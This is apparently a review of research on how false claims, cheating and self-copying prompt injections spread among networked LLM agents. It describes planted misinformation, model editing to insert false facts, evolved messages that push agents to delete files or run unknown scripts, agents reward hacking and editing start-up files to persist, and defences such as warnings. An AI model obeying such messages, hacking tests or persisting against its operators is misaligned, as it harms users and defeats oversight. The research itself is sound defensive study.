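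The misinformed agent stood out for how often the others disagreed with it. In GPT-OSS-120B's WinoGrande debates, an uninformed agent disagreed with the misinformed one 71% of the time and with its uninformed peer only 7%. The misinformed agent therefore won 0.39 switches per debate and the peer 0.05, even though the peer had the higher adoption rate. The figures imply that this count included two uninformed listeners for the misinformed agent and one for the peer, but the misinformed agent still won about four times as many switches per listener.

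Uninformed agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. This may be partly because the last speaker's answer is the most recent one when the next turn begins. However, the adoption rate probably understates the first speaker's influence. The other two agents read its message before giving their first answers, so any agent it persuades immediately never counts as disagreeing.

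An earlier batch of debates shows how easily speaking order can make false information look persuasive. The misinformed agent always spoke last, and on factual questions Llama 3.3 agents adopted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 6% for an uninformed peer. When the main experiment varied the misinformed agent's position, the rates were 32% for the misinformed agent and 39% for an uninformed peer.

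Letting the last speaker decide the group's answer adds to the risk. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than this rule on the ethical questions for all three models, and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS-120B. The gap came mainly from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last.

Uninformed agents also influenced misinformed ones. On the ethical questions, the share of uninformed agents giving the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third, while the share among misinformed agents fell from 53–64% to 31–47%. But in WinoGrande debates among five agents, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Uninformed majorities won mostly by outvoting the misinformed agents rather than convincing them.

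### A one-sentence warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that extra information given to participants might be wrong and telling them to check it against their own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning recovered up to 28 points of accuracy if the last speaker decided and up to 17.5 points if the agents voted. The 17.5-point gain raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on WinoGrande to 65.0%, still far below the 85.2% it reached without false passages. With only one misinformed agent, the warning helped less, and in several cases not at all.

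Under voting, the warning caused no statistically significant drop in scores when the passage was true or absent. In POTEMKIN, by contrast, agents told to scrutinise their tools completed far fewer tasks. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a model can answer many MINT questions from memory but POTEMKIN's agents depended on their tools. The MINT test could also have missed a moderate drop. For GLM-4.7-Flash on factual questions, where true passages helped considerably, the result is compatible with a loss of up to 15 points.

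Adding a verifier agent did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final vote. The verifier read the debate just before the vote and listed claims that the question itself didn't support. This changed 2% to 25% of the final answers, and on the ethical questions it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama 3.3 and 8 points for GLM-4.7-Flash. The verifier came in after the agents had argued for their answers, and it could judge the claims only by its own knowledge.

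None of the agents in these debates called a tool. The researchers put the false text directly into the prompt, so the results don't show how a group would treat the same text in a tool result. They also don't show whether an agent would query a second source before telling the others.

### An agent altered to be persuasive

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a deliberate attack. They imagined a platform that controls every agent's prompt but lets outsiders supply the models. An attacker can't prompt an agent to lie, so they alter the model before it joins.

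The researchers first trained the model to prefer long answers full of supporting evidence, even invented evidence, over short ones. They then edited the model's parameters to replace a stored fact, for example so that it said Kenny Lofton played football instead of baseball. The changes barely affected the model's score on a standard knowledge test, so an ordinary capability check probably wouldn't reveal them.

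The altered agent joined four normal ones for three rounds of open discussion. The models were Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, all small and now very dated. Afterwards, the normal agents gave the false answer for 38% to 51% of the facts in one set of 1,000 and 22% to 43% in another. The rate was only 10% to 18% for claims written to be offensive or harmful, perhaps because the models' safety training helped them resist.

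Training in persuasion mattered much less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. It raised the spread among Vicuna agents from 23% to 42% on the first set of facts, but added only 2 to 4 percentage points for the other two models on either set. Training may have added little for Gemma because it accepts most false answers without persuasion. In a separate test of single agents, Gemma accepted 96% of false answers stated without support, whereas Vicuna accepted 48% of these and 87% of those with invented evidence.

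The normal agents also often lacked the correct answer. When asked directly, the three models were right about only 33% to 51% of the facts in the first set and 13% to 24% in the second. These results are therefore a poor guide to how a group would respond to a false claim about something its members usually get right. Discussion could also weaken the attack. The altered Vicuna agent gave its false answer 99% of the time alone but only 63% after talking to the others.

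The effect of speaking order varied by model. The table shows how often normal agents gave the false answer on the first set of facts.

| Altered agent's position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 42.3% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Random | 48.7% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| Always last | 31.2% | 49.5% | 21.9% |

For Vicuna and Gemma, speaking last was the least effective position, which seems to contradict the MINT results. But Ju and colleagues counted every false answer after the discussion, including those from agents that the altered one persuaded immediately, whereas the adoption rate leaves those agents out. The other agents also have one fewer round to react to an agent that speaks last. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule about which position is most dangerous.

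The false facts could also persist after the conversation ended. The researchers stored the chat logs in a searchable database and later asked normal agents the same questions without the original discussion. Agents that retrieved the ten most relevant excerpts gave the false answer for 40% to 51% of the first set of facts. Similarly, if a company lets its purchasing agents search old conversations, they could repeat Cedar's false price long after the price service has corrected it.

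### False claims that outlast their source

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of persistence over more rounds and with newer models. They compare it to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. One of their motivating cases is a real incident in which paid services filled the web with promotional articles for a smart wristband that didn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it.

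Each group had six agents. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five had to accept it, reject it or say they were uncertain. Each of the 540 claims placed an invented thing in a category, and the claims ranged from highly plausible to impossible. The fabricator first sent messages and published articles on a small simulated web. In each of the next ten rounds, every agent received three search results, messages from its neighbours and a summary of its own earlier conclusions. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could then find.

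| Model | Accepted the claim when asked directly | Accepted it after ten rounds | Claims that all five agents accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 31.8% |

The last two columns average over three patterns of links between agents. Their values are close for most models, which means that groups usually ended up with all or almost none of their agents accepting a claim. The four Qwen models tested accepted even the impossible claims at an average rate of 82.4%.

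The table doesn't show how much of this came from the agents influencing one another. The agents in the first column had seen none of the false articles, so that column isn't an exposure-matched baseline like the one in the MINT study. Five agents that read the articles without exchanging messages might also have accepted many of the claims. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that when a whole group accepts a claim in the first round, the shared articles may be the main cause.

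They then removed the fabricator after the fifth round but left its articles and the agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. They tested this only with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The agents could also still find the false articles, so the result isn't evidence that they would have kept accepting the claims if the articles had been removed.

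This set-up is closer to a false tool result than the MINT debates are, because it includes search results. But the software searched automatically, using the claim as the query. An agent couldn't rephrase the search or check a source outside the simulated web, as a purchasing agent could by visiting Cedar's own site.

General precautions helped little. With Qwen3-8B, reminding agents to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance of the fabricated claims from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labelling the original web pages as official reduced it only to 83.4%. The claims were about invented things, so the agents had little knowledge to check them against, which may be why the reminder helped less than the warning in the MINT debates. Specific corrections, introduced after the fabricator had left, worked better. Articles refuting the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and a correction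 sent directly to every agent reduced it to 27.8%.

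## Experiments on how the links between agents affect spread

Researchers have compared how errors spread through chains, trees, stars and fully connected groups of agents. They disagree about which arrangement is safest, partly because they measure different outcomes. A group can lose a true statement, accept a false one or do its job worse, and the links between agents affect these outcomes differently.

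### One false statement in five kinds of network

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks for teams of two to six agents. The tasks cover software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). In each task, the links between agents form a chain, a converging graph, a fully connected group, a branching tree (where one agent's output goes to several others) or another network, such as one with loops.

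For 226 of the tasks, the researchers add a false statement to one agent's context and measure the share of later responses that treat it as true. One statement gives the wrong port for traffic between two services. An agent that asks whether this traffic runs in both directions, so that it can set up a firewall, counts as influenced because its plan depends on the wrong port. An agent that reports the claim but wants someone to check it first does not count.

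The share was 17.7% for GPT 4.1 mini, 20.7% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 40.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. All four are small models, and only Llama's share differs significantly from the rest. In a separate test with Llama, the share rose from 40% for the least plausible statements to 81% for the most plausible.

Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the responses. Mazumder and colleagues compared two other judges with human labels and found 82% to 85% agreement on this measure, but they don't report the same check for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence of real differences.

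A different set of 232 tasks tests whether true information reaches other agents. One agent receives a requirement containing a unique identifier, and software searches the agents' outputs for exact matches. The score is the furthest distance the identifier travelled, divided by the longest possible distance.

| Measure | Model | Chain | Branching tree | Converging | Fully connected | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
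| False statement treated as true | GPT 4.1 mini | 18.5% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 22.6% | 20.3% |
| False statement treated as true | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.1% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 29.9% | 19.2% |
| False statement treated as true | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 16.7% | 18.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| False statement treated as true | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 33.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 37.7% |
| Marked information survived | GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9% | 77.4% | 49.4% | 100% | 96.2% |
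| Marked information survived | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 76.1% | 64.4% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Marked information survived | Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 91.1% | 81.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Marked information survived | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 20.7% | 100% | 90.4% |

The paper's headline finding, that topology explains 7% to 40% of the variance, applies only to the survival of marked information. Topology explains 0.3% to 4.8% of the variance in the spread of false statements, and this effect is statistically significant only for Llama.

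Even the larger figures need careful interpretation. Marked information survives perfectly in fully connected groups because every agent receives it directly, and no intermediary can lose it. The researchers also designed each task for one pattern of links and didn't run the same task on all five. They checked that an uneven mix of subjects and difficulty levels didn't explain the result, but other differences between the tasks could still contribute.

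### What a merging agent leaves out

Converging graphs have the lowest scores on both measures for every model. They lose the most true information and seem to spread false statements the least. An agent that merges several messages may give little weight to anything that appears in only one of them, which could explain both results.

Mazumder and colleagues illustrate the loss with three agents preparing an application for Kubernetes, a system that runs software packaged as container images. A Configuration Manager passes on the name of a verified image. A Security Auditor, working from different information, names another image. The Deployment Engineer then writes the manifest, the file that tells Kubernetes what to run. Both names reach the engineer as ordinary text with equal standing, and the engineer leaves out the verified one. The manifest is complete and valid, so a check of the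 finished file finds nothing wrong, but the company is about to run a different image from the one it verified.

In a real run with GPT 4.1 mini, one of two agents wrote that all images had to come from an approved private registry and labelled this a critical security constraint. The merging agent's manifest covered the number of copies to run, the rollout of updates and the limits on resources, but left out the registry rule.

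An agent in a chain works from one message, so a requirement in that message has little competition. A merging agent turns several messages into one document, which can look finished without a requirement that only one of them mentioned. The logs partly support this explanation. When one agent's output contained the identifier, the next agent dropped it 16% of the time in GPT 4.1 mini's chains and 33% of the time in its converging graphs. The rates were 3% and 16% for Qwen, 8% and 27% for Gemini, and 40% and 65% for Llama. Of the 90 failures in converging graphs, the merging agent dropped the identifier in 47, never received it in 22, and passed it to a later agent that dropped it in 21. However, the average number of inputs had almost no correlation with the identifier's survival, which is odd if additional inputs make an agent more likely to drop a requirement.

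In the laptop purchase, this habit could help or hurt. Suppose two analysts report to the purchasing agent and only one has seen Cedar's false price of $745. The purchasing agent might ignore that price because the other analyst doesn't mention it. But if both analysts cite $745 and only one adds that it looks wrong, the purchasing agent might ignore the warning. Merging their reports wouldn't help if both analysts got the false price from the same researcher agent. The benchmark's converging graphs don't test this case, because each agent in those graphs reports to only one other agent.

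### How one statement becomes a consensus

*From Spark to Fire* offers a mathematical model of this process, similar to models of epidemics. Each agent *i* has a probability *sᵢ* of having adopted a false statement, by asserting it or relying on it. In each round, every agent that has adopted the statement has one chance to pass it to each agent that reads its output, and succeeds with probability β. An agent that has already adopted it gives it up with probability δ, for example because it checks the facts. The probability for the next round is:

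(1 − δ)*sᵢ* + (1 − *sᵢ*)[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*sⱼ*)]

The product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The group has reached a false consensus when the average probability stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

In tests with five fully connected agents, the best-fitting value of β was 0.37, so an analyst that reads one colleague citing Cedar's false price has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. With two such colleagues the chance is 1 − 0.63², or about 60%, and with four it is 84%. The model treats these chances as independent, even if all four colleagues copied the same price service.

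The researchers also derive that, while few agents have adopted the statement, it should spread if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the matrix of links, which roughly measures how strongly the network recirculates messages. For five agents, ρ is 4 in a fully connected group, 2 in a star with two-way links, and 0 in a one-way chain, where messages never return to an earlier agent.

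A chain can therefore never trigger the warning. Yet in the researchers' test of a five-agent chain, 92% of the agents repeated the injected text. A statement can reach every agent without circulating, as long as each agent passes it on once. The researchers describe the condition as a heuristic, and it can't establish that a chain is safe.

The full equation does better and closely matches the results of these tests, but this is a weak test because each curve has only four data points and the equation has two adjustable parameters. The tests also tracked a meaningless codeword, so they measured copying rather than acceptance of a claim. When the researchers fitted the equation to logs of simulated attacks with false claims, its typical error was about 17 percentage points.

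### Starting at the centre, and sounding official

The researchers then tested six frameworks, each with three or four agents, by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's standing instructions. In five frameworks every agent eventually repeated the notice or relied on it, and in LangChain 89.2% did. Having a reviewer on the team didn't reliably stop the spread. But an agent has good reason to trust its standing instructions, and the others may have had no way to know that the notice was out of date.

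In the two star-shaped frameworks, spread depended heavily on where the error started. An error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, but when the error started with a worker, the final rate was only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The coordinator links all the workers, so a worker's error spreads only if the coordinator repeats it. However, coordinators may filter errors less well than these low rates suggest. In a group of four, one affected worker would already make the rate 25%. Unless the count excluded the worker where the error started, that worker often didn't repeat the error itself, perhaps because the coordinator never called on it.

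An outside attacker usually can't edit an agent's standing instructions, so in another test the researchers inserted a false claim into a single message and checked whether it affected the group's final product. The tasks involved data analysis, maths and general knowledge. A plainly worded claim usually had a success rate near zero, though it reached 46.7% for MetaGPT on the maths tasks. The same kind of claim succeeded far more often when the researchers presented it as a compliance matter or an urgent security fix. The table gives averages over the three kinds of task.

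| Framework | Pattern | Presented as compliance | Presented as a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 92.2% | 100% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 99.4% | 89.5% |
| AutoGen | Fully connected | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| CAMEL | Fully connected | 100% | 99.4% |
| CrewAI | Star | 43.4% | 41.1% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 99.4% |

The wording of the claim made much more difference than how the agents were linked. CrewAI and LangGraph both link agents in a star, yet the attack succeeded more than twice as often in LangGraph. The gap must come from something other than the layout of the links, such as how the coordinator assigns work and reuses the results.

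These rates probably don't apply to a false price stated on its own. A message about company policy is partly an instruction, so an agent may comply with it without judging whether it is true. The paper also doesn't name the model that ran the agents, which makes it hard to guess how a current model would perform.

*From Spark to Fire* also claims that a false consensus becomes harder to reverse over time. It reports that agents did an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step 6. A later correction would follow more contaminated work even if the agents accepted it immediately, so these figures show how much work they would have to redo, not whether they resist correction.

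### Faulty agents in chains and hierarchies

An older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024), had clearer results on structure. The researchers made one agent faulty in each of six systems, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by using software to insert errors into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now long out of date.

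Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, by 10.5% in flat systems, where the agents all talk to one another, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, without explaining the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to the senior agent, which sees several answers to the same question. In one of these systems, two debaters argue and a judge decides. Having a second answer may help more than the hierarchy itself.

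The mix of tasks may also have favoured the hierarchical systems. Faulty agents lowered performance most on code, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% on translation. One linear system and one flat system could only write code, while both hierarchical systems did all four kinds of task, so coding probably counted for less in the hierarchical average.

Losses in linear systems could be reduced without changing the links between agents. In one linear coding system, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues then added a line to each agent's instructions that let it challenge what it received, and the score recovered to 70.7.

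These scores don't measure whether other agents believed an error. Sometimes an error helped, as when an inserted bug prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older bug. In the clearest case of a false belief, all six systems accepted faulty code that had a comment saying the bug had been corrected.

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested a wider range of bad agents. Their benchmark has 300 attacks in fields such as finance and healthcare, and they ran it on ten models. The agents worked under a central coordinator, took turns in a fixed order or handed the task to one another as they saw fit. Some attacks use ordinary prompt injection, while others corrupt the agents themselves:

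- A Byzantine agent produces inconsistent or nonsensical output.
- Colluding agents secretly work together towards the attacker's goal. Two colluding analysts could both vouch for Cedar, and the purchasing agent might take this as independent confirmation.
- Contradicting agents have similar jobs and deliberately give conflicting information, such as prices of $745 and $845 for the same laptop.

Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that multi-agent systems are highly vulnerable to these attacks. They usually count an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen action occurs, but they also count an attack by a contradicting agent as successful if the group fails to finish its task. An attack would therefore count as successful if a purchasing agent refused to order until someone confirmed Cedar's price, even though that agent had accepted nothing false.

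### Where the results can be compared

| Study | What the researchers planted | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mazumder and colleagues | A false statement in one agent's context | Later responses that treat it as true |
| Mazumder and colleagues | A true requirement with an identifier | How far the exact identifier travels |
| *From Spark to Fire* | An outdated notice or a false claim | Agents that repeat or rely on it, or final products it affects |
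| Huang and colleagues | Mistakes in one agent's work | The fall in the group's task score |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Malicious prompts, tool results or agents | The attacker's chosen action or, in some attacks, an unfinished task |

Two studies suggest that errors do more damage when they start with an agent that directs others. *From Spark to Fire* provides the stronger evidence, from its tests of star-shaped networks. Huang and colleagues found that coding scores were 4 to 5 points lower when the faulty agent assigned the work than when it wrote the code. This result adds little evidence because the difference is only about seven or eight problems on a 164-problem test.

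There is also some agreement that an agent with several inputs can discount an error that appears in only one. This would explain the small losses in the hierarchies and the low false-statement scores in converging graphs. It is also consistent with the debates, where two uninformed agents could outvote a misinformed one.

The studies differ on which pattern of links is most dangerous. Chains did worst in Huang and colleagues' study and for Llama in AgentCollabBench, but the other three models in that benchmark did worst in fully connected groups. In *From Spark to Fire*, the outdated notice reached nearly every agent in every framework, so the patterns can't be ranked from its results. MetaGPT appears as a chain in two of the studies, but its results can't be compared because one study measured whether its agents repeated a notice and the other measured how much worse its work became. A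 team could repeat an outdated notice in every message and still write code that passes its tests.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Agents can also copy what their neighbours do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer to pass.

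Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. The other 191 ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. At most six of the 191 agents, or about 3%, could have seen the planted cheat by that first round, so most of the early cheating must have started elsewhere. One cause may have been seeing honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents that saw six teammates submit honest code and fail the test cheated 14% of the time, while none cheated when the record was empty.

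The comparison between 44% and 2% wasn't randomised, since agents were more likely to have a cheating neighbour in later rounds. Vaid's experiments on small teams are better evidence that the agents were copying. When the shared record contained one cheat marked as accepted, 96% of Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it contained none. Other models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat.

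The pattern of links made no clear difference to how far cheating spread. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. Warnings had a larger effect. When the planted honest agents posted messages about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without the warnings.

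These results show the spread of conduct, not of a factual belief. The copied code contains no factual claim and, unlike the self-copying messages in other experiments, no request to pass it on. An agent can cheat while knowing that the test is wrong and that the rules forbid cheating. In one team experiment, admitting in a note that the test was faulty reduced cheating by Luna agents only from 95% to 81%. Correcting a false price should have a larger effect, because an agent trying to buy the cheapest laptops would have no reason to choose Cedar once it accepted that the real price was $845.

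The cheating also didn't carry over to new work in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

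## Experiments with messages that make agents pass them on

A false price spreads because it is relevant to the work. The analyst repeats "Cedar, $745" because its job is to compare prices, and an agent that plans staff holidays would have no reason to mention it. A self-copying message also gets the agent that reads it to pass it on. Suppose Cedar's product notes include an instruction to recommend Cedar and copy the notes into every report. If the researcher agent obeys, the analyst receives the instruction as well as the recommendation, and the notes can then reach agents whose work has nothing to do with laptops.

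The rest of the message can be an opinion, a command or a harmless remark instead of a false claim. These experiments therefore measure how often agents obey a request to pass something on, which is only weak evidence about whether they would accept Cedar's false price. But a self-copying message can also contain a false claim, and sometimes that claim persuades an agent to act.

### Early demonstrations

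Researchers began demonstrating self-copying attacks on language-model agents in 2024. One, Agent Smith, used an adversarial image that spread from one agent's memory to others through simulated conversations. An "AI worm" by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi spread by email. Each assistant automatically stored its incoming mail, retrieved the malicious message while drafting a new email, and so sent a copy to the next user.

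*Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, was one of the first demonstrations that a text-only attack can spread among connected agents. An agent that obeys the planted text includes it in its own output, which the next agent reads, so the attacker needs access to only one agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks through shared files, classes this as direct transmission from model to model.

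Such messages can also arise without anyone deliberately writing them. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI found that training its models against attacks produced injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

### Six agents on a coding project

In the email worm, storage software did part of the copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that spread only by persuading each new agent to adopt them and pass them on. The first experiment used a team of six coding agents that shared a computer and could message one another. One agent was instructed to spread an ideology, and its only tool was private messaging. The other five had ordinary coding tasks.

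The researchers used an evolutionary search to find instructions that spread an ideology effectively. The ideologies were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. A language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote a pool of candidate instructions. Software then tested each candidate in four runs and scored how far the ideology had spread. The best candidates formed the basis of the next generation, and the search usually ran for nine generations.

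Each coding agent kept a private memory file, which a judge model scored from 0 to 3 at the end. Only a 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the ideology, counted as an infection, which is stricter than counting agents that mention the subject. However, just before the end, every agent was warned that its context would disappear and given a last chance to save what mattered to it. This may have encouraged some agents to write about the conversation they had just had.

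Concern for whales spread through teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began writing software to translate whale calls. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents abandoned their tasks and altered start-up files so that the message would reappear. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 runs an agent sent a command to the service that holds the cloud computer's settings.

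The first agent did much of the spreading itself. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let it contact only one teammate, which could then contact the rest, far fewer agents adopted the ideology. The search for messages had used teams in which the first agent could contact every teammate, so it had never selected for messages that a second agent would pass on.

### A chain of agents with erased context

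The second experiment tested this. Two agents met for ten turns each, and then the software erased their conversation. If the second agent had saved the message in its files, it started a conversation with a new agent, with no memory of the first. The researchers divided a fixed number of meetings at each hop among the agents infected at the previous hop, so the infection rate at a hop estimates the average chance of transmission.

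Ideologies often changed as they spread. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights but kept the practice of treating the next agent as real. A message about American dominance turned into notes about the processor and operating system that the agents ran on. Infection rates could stay high despite these changes, so a message can keep spreading after its original claim has gone. The search found that demanding exact copying partly solved this problem.

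Papadopoulos and colleagues also evolved messages that made agents write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly alter how a programming tool labels files, delete files from a user's home directory, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four kinds of message spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. A message asking agents to send out secrets failed completely on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

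Harmful ideologies never spread among Haiku agents in this experiment, but the request to delete files did spread. The message falsely described the files as rubbish left by a previous user, so deleting them looked like routine tidying. Haiku's resistance to harmful requests therefore depended on recognising the harm, and a false statement about who owned the files was enough to prevent that.

### Why identity files matter

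Each agent in the chain had a general memory file and an identity file. The identity file described the agent's character and aims, and the software inserted it into the agent's standing instructions every time the agent woke. The design comes from OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. Agents could edit their own identity files, and most infected agents saved the message there.

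| Where the message was | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed because the sender didn't spread it | Failed because the recipient didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's identity file, placed by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| A later agent's identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the message in another file often ignored it or never read it. When they tried to spread it, they succeeded a little over half the time, compared with about 71% for agents with the message in their identity files. So most of the difference in how often the two groups spread the message came from agents that didn't try. But the agents chose where to save the message, and those that kept it out of their identity files may have been less convinced to begin with.

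A company could prevent agents from editing their own standing instructions, which are the most effective hiding place for a self-copying message. But a false price saved in an ordinary notes file would remain.

### Differences between models and settings

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the messages that demanded an action. Even the first agent, which had the message in its identity file, deleted it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was blank. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. So a model's resistance to one kind of message doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another, and neither does its general capability. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

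The comparison isn't entirely even, because the researchers tuned the messages on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, and a message tuned on another model might spread better among agents using that model. They tried tuning messages against Sonnet 4.6, but without success. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Agents with blank identity files were easier to infect. Agents with coding tasks spread the messages less, mostly because they kept working on leftover project files and didn't pass anything on. Describing the other agent as a contact on a social network made agents more suspicious. In a local imitation of such a network, where messages had to spread through posts, the search found no message that spread well by persuasion alone.

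### A short warning

The strongest protection was a paragraph added to the identity file. It warned that some agents carried ideas that spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. With this warning, none of the four action messages spread. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then ran the evolutionary search against warned Haiku agents. In 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, no message got past the first hop. Occasionally an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the message on.

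This is good evidence that the warning works against messages of this kind, but a stronger search was available. The same search had earlier failed to find a file-deletion message that spread among unwarned Haiku agents. The researchers found one only by giving the job to Claude Code, a coding agent, running on a more capable model, and they don't report using that method against the warning. A company would also need to know whether warned agents refuse legitimate requests to forward something, such as a product recall.

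The warning works because a self-copying message has to include some form of request to copy it. The warning gives an agent nothing to look for in a false price, which includes no such request.

A filter for unusual language would be less dependable. The evolved messages were often about consciousness, survival and science-fiction networks, but so were new messages from Kimi that had not gone through selection. Consciousness or persistence was a theme in 99% of the evolved messages and 96% of the unselected ones. Removing such themes usually reduced spread, especially for harmful messages, but the search also found messages that spread well without them.

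### When an outbreak grows

The standard way to predict an outbreak is to calculate how many new infections each infected agent causes on average. If an infected agent meets *d* uninfected agents and infects each with probability *q*, this reproduction number is

*R* = *dq*

If *R* is below one, each round of infections is smaller on average than the last, so the outbreak dies out. An outbreak with *R* above one can grow until uninfected agents become scarce.

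Suppose each infected agent meets three others. In the chain experiment, *q* is 0.55 when the message is in the agent's identity file, so *R* is 3 × 0.55, or 1.65. One infected agent then leads on average to 1.65 new infections in the first round, 2.7 in the second and about 12 in the fifth. When the message is in another file, *q* is 0.17 and *R* is 0.51. If every infected agent stored it there, the outbreak would average 1/(1 − 0.51), or about two agents including the first.

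An outbreak can also die out by chance when *R* is above one. If each contact has a 55% chance of being infected, the first agent has a 9% chance of infecting none of its three contacts, and the outbreak has about a 15% chance of dying out at some point. Reducing contacts from three to one would cut *R* to 0.55 without making any agent more resistant.

In the laptop purchase, each agent reports to only one other, so *R* can't exceed one, but the message would still get from the researcher to the purchasing agent 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55).

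### Mutation and recovery

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this model to unsafe strategies, such as stealing the answers to a task instead of solving it. The paper uses "mutation" to mean that an agent starts behaving unsafely without having caught the behaviour from another agent. As with prompt injection, at least one mutation can be likely in a large group even if the chance at each decision is very small. Making mutations rarer leads to fewer outbreaks, but it doesn't change *R*, so it doesn't slow an outbreak that has already begun.

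Faster recovery lowers *R* because it gives an infected agent less time to reach others. If an agent contacts six others an hour and takes half an hour to recover, it makes three contacts while infected. Halving the recovery time would reduce *R* from 1.65 to 0.83. But an agent that recovers because someone wipes its context can catch the same strategy again.

The chain experiment complicates the simple model in two ways. A message can change as it spreads, so *q* may differ from one hop to the next. Warned agents also sometimes cured infected ones, so recovery can spread by contact, which the model leaves out.

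Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios such as approving a refund or releasing software, to measure how readily agents continue someone else's unsafe work. A version of Qwen with weakened safety training began each harmful task and stopped just before the harmful action. The tested model then received this history, presented as its own earlier work, and was told to continue. For comparison, it also received an ordinary task and a direct request to do the same harm.

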